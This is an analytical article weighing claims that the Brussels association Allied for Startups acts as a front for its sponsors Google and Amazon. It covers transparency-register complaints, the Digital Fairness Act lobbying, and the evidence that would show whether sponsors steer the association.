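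The same three MEPs had already written to the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, about "shell organizations" that claim to speak for small businesses while promoting their funders' interests. According to Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament*, they asked the EU to suspend any group that had broken the transparency rules.

*Is Big Tech lobbying you*, a briefing for MEPs by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, lists Allied for Startups among "astroturfing associations", meaning groups that imitate a grassroots movement. The two organisations say that these associations only pretend to represent smaller companies, take big tech's money and argue for its agenda. The first claim is the hardest to sustain against Allied for Startups, because its member associations do represent startups.

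### What happened to the complaints

The complaints were still pending in February 2023, and the secretariat does not seem to have published an outcome. The Transparency Register Management Board's *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022* does not name the registrants involved in complaints, but it reports that the secretariat received 65 new complaints in 2022, up from 29 in 2021. The secretariat rejected ten as inadmissible and closed 44, which left 11 under investigation at the end of the year. If it accepted the MEPs' complaint about Allied for Startups, that complaint must have been one of the 11. The secretariat imposed no sanctions under the complaints procedure in 2022, but it had not yet decided those 11 cases.

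The secretariat probably never removed Allied for Startups from the register, because the association still had its old registration number in late 2025, and organisations that rejoin after a removal get a new one. The secretariat could still have suspended it temporarily, since a suspension would not have changed the number.

Even if the secretariat closed the case in the association's favour, this would be fairly weak evidence that the MEPs were wrong. In February 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration, criticised how the secretariat had handled complaints about two other organisations. These were a consultancy and an association accused of hiding their funding sources and their links to the food industry and to each other. According to *Ombudsman calls on EU Transparency Register Secretariat to improve how it investigates* (2024), the secretariat asked both for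 clarification but did little to assess their answers, and it defined "affiliation" too narrowly. The ombudsman suggested checking doubtful information against independent sources.

The Transparency Register Secretariat disputed the criticism, maintaining in its *Note on the concrete actions taken by the Secretariat* that its investigations were already "thorough and meaningful". But at around the same time it was dealing with the complaint about Allied for Startups, which raised the same kind of question about undisclosed links and funding.

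In 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl opened a hotline for anonymous tips about big tech lobbying, with support from MEPs of several parties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *LobbyLeaks, new hotline to expose shady Big Tech lobbying, is launched* credits the MEPs' 2022 complaints as the inspiration. Staff of the EU institutions can use the hotline to pass on what lobbyists send them, which could reveal evidence of instructions from a sponsor.

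### The defence, and a narrower criticism

Allied for Startups answered that its member associations vote on its mandate every year and that it has been on the register since 2015.

The annual vote is the better of these arguments because companies have no part in it. However, a yearly mandate can only set general priorities, which somebody then has to turn into positions on specific clauses of laws. Members could, for instance, vote for lighter regulation of startups without ever discussing targeted advertising. The vote would be a much stronger defence if the association published the mandate alongside its position papers, so that outsiders could compare them.

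The MEPs accused Allied for Startups of hiding its connections. Its registration since 2015 would rebut a claim that it lobbied without registering, but it doesn't answer this accusation, because a registered group can still leave things out of its entry. LobbyControl reported that Allied for Startups later had to correct its lobbying budget, which it had understated.

Google and Amazon denied the MEPs' accusations, but their sponsorship of Allied for Startups is well documented. SOMO's *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying* also names Amazon as a sponsor, and Google has declared its own link in the register. The companies' dispute with the MEPs is therefore about whether they hid or directed the association's lobbying.

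Georg Riekeles, an associate director at the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, made a narrower criticism than the MEPs did. He accepted that the groups were sincere but faulted them for not being open about their backers. This criticism is easier to defend than the charge that they are fronts, because it doesn't require showing that anyone gave orders.

Riekeles was harsher about Google in *EU ethics reform*, a mid-2023 opinion article for the European Policy Centre. He wrote that Google sponsored close to 60 Brussels-based organisations listed in the register, including Allied for Startups, and doubted that the €6.5 million it had declared for lobbying could cover all this. He contrasted these groups with others, such as Danish Entrepreneurs, whose Google funding he said was missing from the company's filings. The article partly helps Allied for Startups, because anyone who checked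 Google's entry could find the link, even if the association itself said little about it.

The Transparency Register Management Board has some sympathy with the concern about openness. In its 2022 report, the board said that the public increasingly wants to know whose interests an organisation promotes, and it described affiliation, membership "and even sponsorship" as information that registrants have to provide. The form's guidelines are less firm, as they let registrants judge which sponsors are relevant.

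Riekeles wanted the largest lobbyists to disclose their sponsorship "project-by-project, euro-by-euro", and a secretariat with real powers to investigate and punish. Under that disclosure rule, the public could learn from Google what it pays Allied for Startups, even if the association's own disclosure requirements stayed the same.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The dispute resumed in February 2026 over the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission had yet to propose. The act could restrict addictive app design and "unfair personalisation" in advertising, according to The Irish Times' *Tech firms lobby EU commissioner Michael McGrath in advance of law* (2026). Options under discussion in early 2025 included switching off addictive features by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to an extract from Corporate Europe Observatory's report on the lobbying,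 in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The extract gives late 2026 as the expected date for the proposal.

Corporate Europe Observatory alleged in a report that technology companies and their associations were trying to weaken or stop the law. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited six companies and ten associations named in the report to respond. Nine, including Allied for Startups, Apple and TikTok, rejected the claims. Six, including Google and Meta, did not reply, and CCIA declined to comment.

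In its reply of 23 February, Allied for Startups denied that it had tried to prevent new digital rights protections. It said that it fully supports consumer protection, and it set out what it had asked the Commission for:

- The new law should not duplicate existing rules, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.
- It should avoid broad restrictions on lawful targeted advertising, which startups use to find customers and grow. The association argued that such restrictions would hurt young companies disproportionately and leave consumers with fewer alternatives to established firms.
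- It should not favour one business model over another, since many startups use advertising revenue to offer free or cheap services.

This reply is reasoned, but part of the accusation could still be true, because an association can support a law and still lobby to make it weaker than campaigners want. The reply also relies heavily on the word "lawful". Advertising that complies with today's rules is lawful by definition, but the Commission is considering whether to change those rules. Saying that a new law should leave lawful advertising alone therefore doesn't settle which practices should remain lawful.

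The reply doesn't discuss who funds the association, so it leaves the front-group charge where it was.

### From money to positions

Critics infer that Allied for Startups shares its sponsors' positions because they fund it. That inference is weak on targeted advertising, because startups have their own reasons to hold the same view. A new company with few customers and a small budget can use targeted advertising to reach the people most likely to buy. A company that earns its money from advertising may lose revenue if the adverts become less effective. Legal advice on a new rule also costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than it costs Google.

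Corporate Europe Observatory itself reported that European technology companies also attacked the planned act, so opposition doesn't come only from American companies and the groups they fund. Some of these companies are large, though, and Spotify's interests may be closer to Google's than to a startup's.

Startups also have reasons to support tighter rules. They pay Google, Meta and Amazon for advertising, and some sell alternatives that don't track users and would benefit from such rules. A startup association could reasonably have supported or opposed tighter rules, or asked for stricter limits on only the largest platforms.

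The agreement is only weak evidence that sponsors steer the association's positions, and an example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose steering is initially thought as likely as not, and that a steered association would oppose broad limits on targeted advertising 95% of the time and an independent one 70% of the time. Learning that Allied for Startups opposes them would raise the probability of steering from 50% to only about 58%. If it had supported the limits, the probability would have fallen to about 14%. A single clear disagreement with a sponsor would therefore be stronger evidence against steering than several agreements would be for it.

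Sponsors can also benefit from an association they don't steer, by finding groups that already agree with them and paying those groups to do more of the same work. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that big tech funds a network of associations, consultancies and think tanks to repeat its message, which makes support for that message look broader than it is. It cites a leaked Google memo about mobilising academic, think-tank and transatlantic allies to "reset the political narrative". The memo is evidence of Google's strategy, but that description doesn't include startup associations among the allies. If the sponsorship works this way, the people at Allied for Startups can be entirely sincere and Google still benefits. Lawmakers would then have good reason to want to know about the payment, which is close to Riekeles's point.

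Better evidence would have to come from the way the association reaches its positions:

| Evidence | Would suggest steering by sponsors | Would suggest independence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting records | A sponsor's wording enters a paper before members see it | Staff or members write the draft and turn down sponsors' edits |
| Votes | Members approve only a general mandate | Members vote on the specific position, and some dissent |
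| Timing | A position changes soon after a sponsor joins or leaves | The position is older than the sponsorship |
| Conflicts of interest | The association stays silent when members want something a sponsor opposes | It backs a rule that would cost a sponsor money |

Allied for Startups doesn't appear to publish its internal drafting records or vote counts, but outsiders can still look for conflicts of interest. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory points to ACT, which it accuses of intervening several times in antitrust cases on Apple's side, against app developers' interests. Nothing comparable seems to be on record against Allied for Startups.

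It is also hard to find a clear case of Allied for Startups opposing Google or Amazon. Much of its work is on subjects where the two companies have no obvious disagreement with startups. At least four of the 12 recent items on its news page are about venture capital, visas for skilled workers or a common legal form for companies across the EU. These items are evidence that the association works on startups' own problems, but not of what it does when a sponsor and its members want different things.

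The German Startup Association has asked for the Digital Markets Act to be widened, which could bring new obligations for Google and Amazon. If Allied for Startups asked the Commission for the same change, that would be strong evidence that it is independent of big tech. Silence would be harder to interpret, because other member associations may disagree with the German one.
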